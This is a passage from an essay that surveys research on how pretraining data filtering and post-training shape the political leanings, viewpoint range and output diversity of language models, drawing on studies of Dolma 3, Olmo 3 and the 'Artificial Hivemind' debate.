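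*Data Caricatures* (2025) examined African American Language, the varieties of English associated with Black Americans. These made up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in twelve open corpora, far below Black Americans' share of the US population. Most of the 16 automated filters the study tested were more likely to keep mainstream white American English than African American Language. Some of the text that got through poorly represented how people speak, so raising the share alone might teach a model a caricature of these varieties.

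None of this shows that the filters changed the opinions a finished model expresses. People who write in the same dialect disagree with one another as much as anyone else does, so removing a dialect does not necessarily remove an opinion. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites evidence from tabular data, where routine cleaning removed records of disadvantaged groups and made the resulting models less fair. For language models, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that removing toxic pages made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. Neither finding shows an effect on the range of opinions a model expresses.

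A developer could test whether quality filtering narrows the range of views a model expresses by training one model on unfiltered web pages and another on the pages the filter kept, giving both the same post-training, and asking both the same contested questions many times. No one appears to have published such an experiment at a realistic scale. Developers may have their own reason to try it, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large enough models with a limited supply of text can do best with no filter.

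### The politics of Dolma 3

Without that experiment, the next best evidence comes from comparing existing corpora with the models trained on them. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled English documents from several collections, including Dolma 3, and used language models to label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

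| Collection | Used for | Left | Right | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 Mix | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Better and worse answers in pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

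Every collection leaned left, but the two most heavily curated pretraining collections, Dolma 3 and Dolmino, leaned left the least. If quality filtering strongly favoured one side, we would expect these two to lean the most. But the collections come from different years and sources, so this is weak evidence about the filters.

Ceron and colleagues then asked each model about 239 policy statements, in many wordings, and compared its positions on eight issues with those in its training text. The average correlation was 0.88. But the pretraining corpora also correlated with one another on these issues, at 0.96 on average, so a model's positions would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation.

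### What post-training does to opinions

The last two rows of the table are far more lopsided than the others, so there is reason to look at post-training separately. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested three base models (models fresh from pretraining) and their post-trained versions on questions from a large American election survey. The base models mostly scored near the political centre. They gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. The post-trained versions all moved close to the average strong Democrat and became about as consistent as strong partisans.

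This is the best direct evidence of narrowing in political views, although it covers only three pairs of models and one country's politics. Ceron and colleagues found that most base models already lean the same way as their post-trained versions, but that the base models' leanings were weak and their answers inconsistent. Both findings could be true if pretraining supplies a slight leaning and post-training makes it stronger and more consistent.

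*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled experiments, in which post-training amplified imbalances of opinion already present in the corpus. If post-training moved a model from favouring one side 60 percent of the time to favouring it 95 percent of the time, its effective number of answers would fall from 1.96 to 1.22. The corpus would have determined the majority opinion, but the narrowing would have happened during post-training.

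Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, located the loss of variety more precisely. They studied thirteen versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all built from the same base model and therefore the same pretraining corpus. They collected sixteen answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage across fifteen tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

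| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from pairs of answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which writes out its reasoning first | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. The RL-Zero versions skipped the other two stages and kept nearly all their variety. All the versions had the same pretraining corpus, so it cannot explain the difference between 34 and 93 percent.

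Text selection may still explain the loss of variety, through the example answers used later in training. Think learned from about 2.3 million of these, all written by two other language models. Instruct started from that version of Think, trained on examples from a wider range of sources, and regained a median of 40 percent of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore attribute the loss more to the choice of examples than to the training method. The example answers seem to have reduced Olmo 3's variety more than the selection of trillions of tokens for its corpus did.

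On tasks with checkable answers, part of the drop in variety came from the model making fewer mistakes. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, Think lost 78 percent of its variety, yet its answers still often contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected several points of view or confusion.

### Disagreement over the Artificial Hivemind

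If developers train on similar text, their models may also come to resemble each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than seventy models on a hundred open-ended requests, putting each request to each model fifty times. It scored how similar the answers were, on a scale where unrelated answers usually get 0.1 to 0.2. For 79 percent of the model-and-request combinations, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

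In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated answers are the wrong comparison, because two metaphors about time will score as similar even if one compares it to a river and the other to a thief. They found that pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request does not account for all of the similarity.

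The comparison with people is still missing. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of human writers might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues leave open whether pretraining data, post-training or something else made the answers alike. Studies comparing base and post-trained models point mainly to post-training. They are less useful for explaining why models from different companies converge, since training on the same web pages and on other models' answers could both contribute.

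### How excluded views can return

After Uthman's decree, Muslim scholars could still read Ibn Masud's wordings in commentaries. Users of a language model can likewise paste an excluded text into the prompt or let the model search for it. *Deep Ignorance* finds that models trained without the biology text could still use that information when a prompt supplied it. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that filtering could suppress viewpoints, but also names added context and post-training as ways to restore what is missing. But search has its own biases. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* finds that when a system retrieves state media aimed at foreign readers, its answers in different languages diverge even more.

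Users can also train a model further if its developer has released it, as Meta did with Llama 2. How much this restores depends on what is missing. Waight and colleagues changed the slant of Llama 2's answers by training it on a few thousand articles, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted relearning the biology through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. An opinion may be easier to restore than a body of technical knowledge, because a model trained on both sides of an argument only needs to change how often it gives each one, but this is a guess from two very different experiments. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a more organised version, called Modular Pluralism, in which developers train separate models on the writings of different communities and combine the models' answers.

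Most people will only change a model's instructions, not its training corpus. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that telling models to favour individual rights or government authority strongly changed how far they accepted limits on rights. Google's Gemma 3 27B changed the most and Claude Sonnet 4 the least. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models kept the same position across all versions of the prompt in 118 of 216 cases. Translating the question had the strongest effect on the rest.

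Models adopt some viewpoints better than others. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that larger models are better at playing political roles, but when told to be both authoritarian and left-wing, they managed the left-wing part more reliably. Telling a model to answer as a citizen of some country is also limited, because it treats everyone there as having the same opinion.

The past is even harder to imitate. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that modern models did badly when prompted to write as if it were 1914, and some broke character in as many as a fifth of their answers. Further training on period text helped, but human readers could still tell the output from real period writing. Only a model pretrained on books of the period was sure to avoid anachronism, so the original pretraining corpus may be hard to replace for some viewpoints.

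Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the prompting stage alone cannot fix the loss of variety, but the change they tested was turning off the model's written reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues instead reworded the request, for example by asking for a metaphor that most models would not choose. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 to about 35 percent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could have been chance. Rewording seems to bring out minority answers that a model already gives occasionally, but there is much less evidence that it can recover a view the model never learned.
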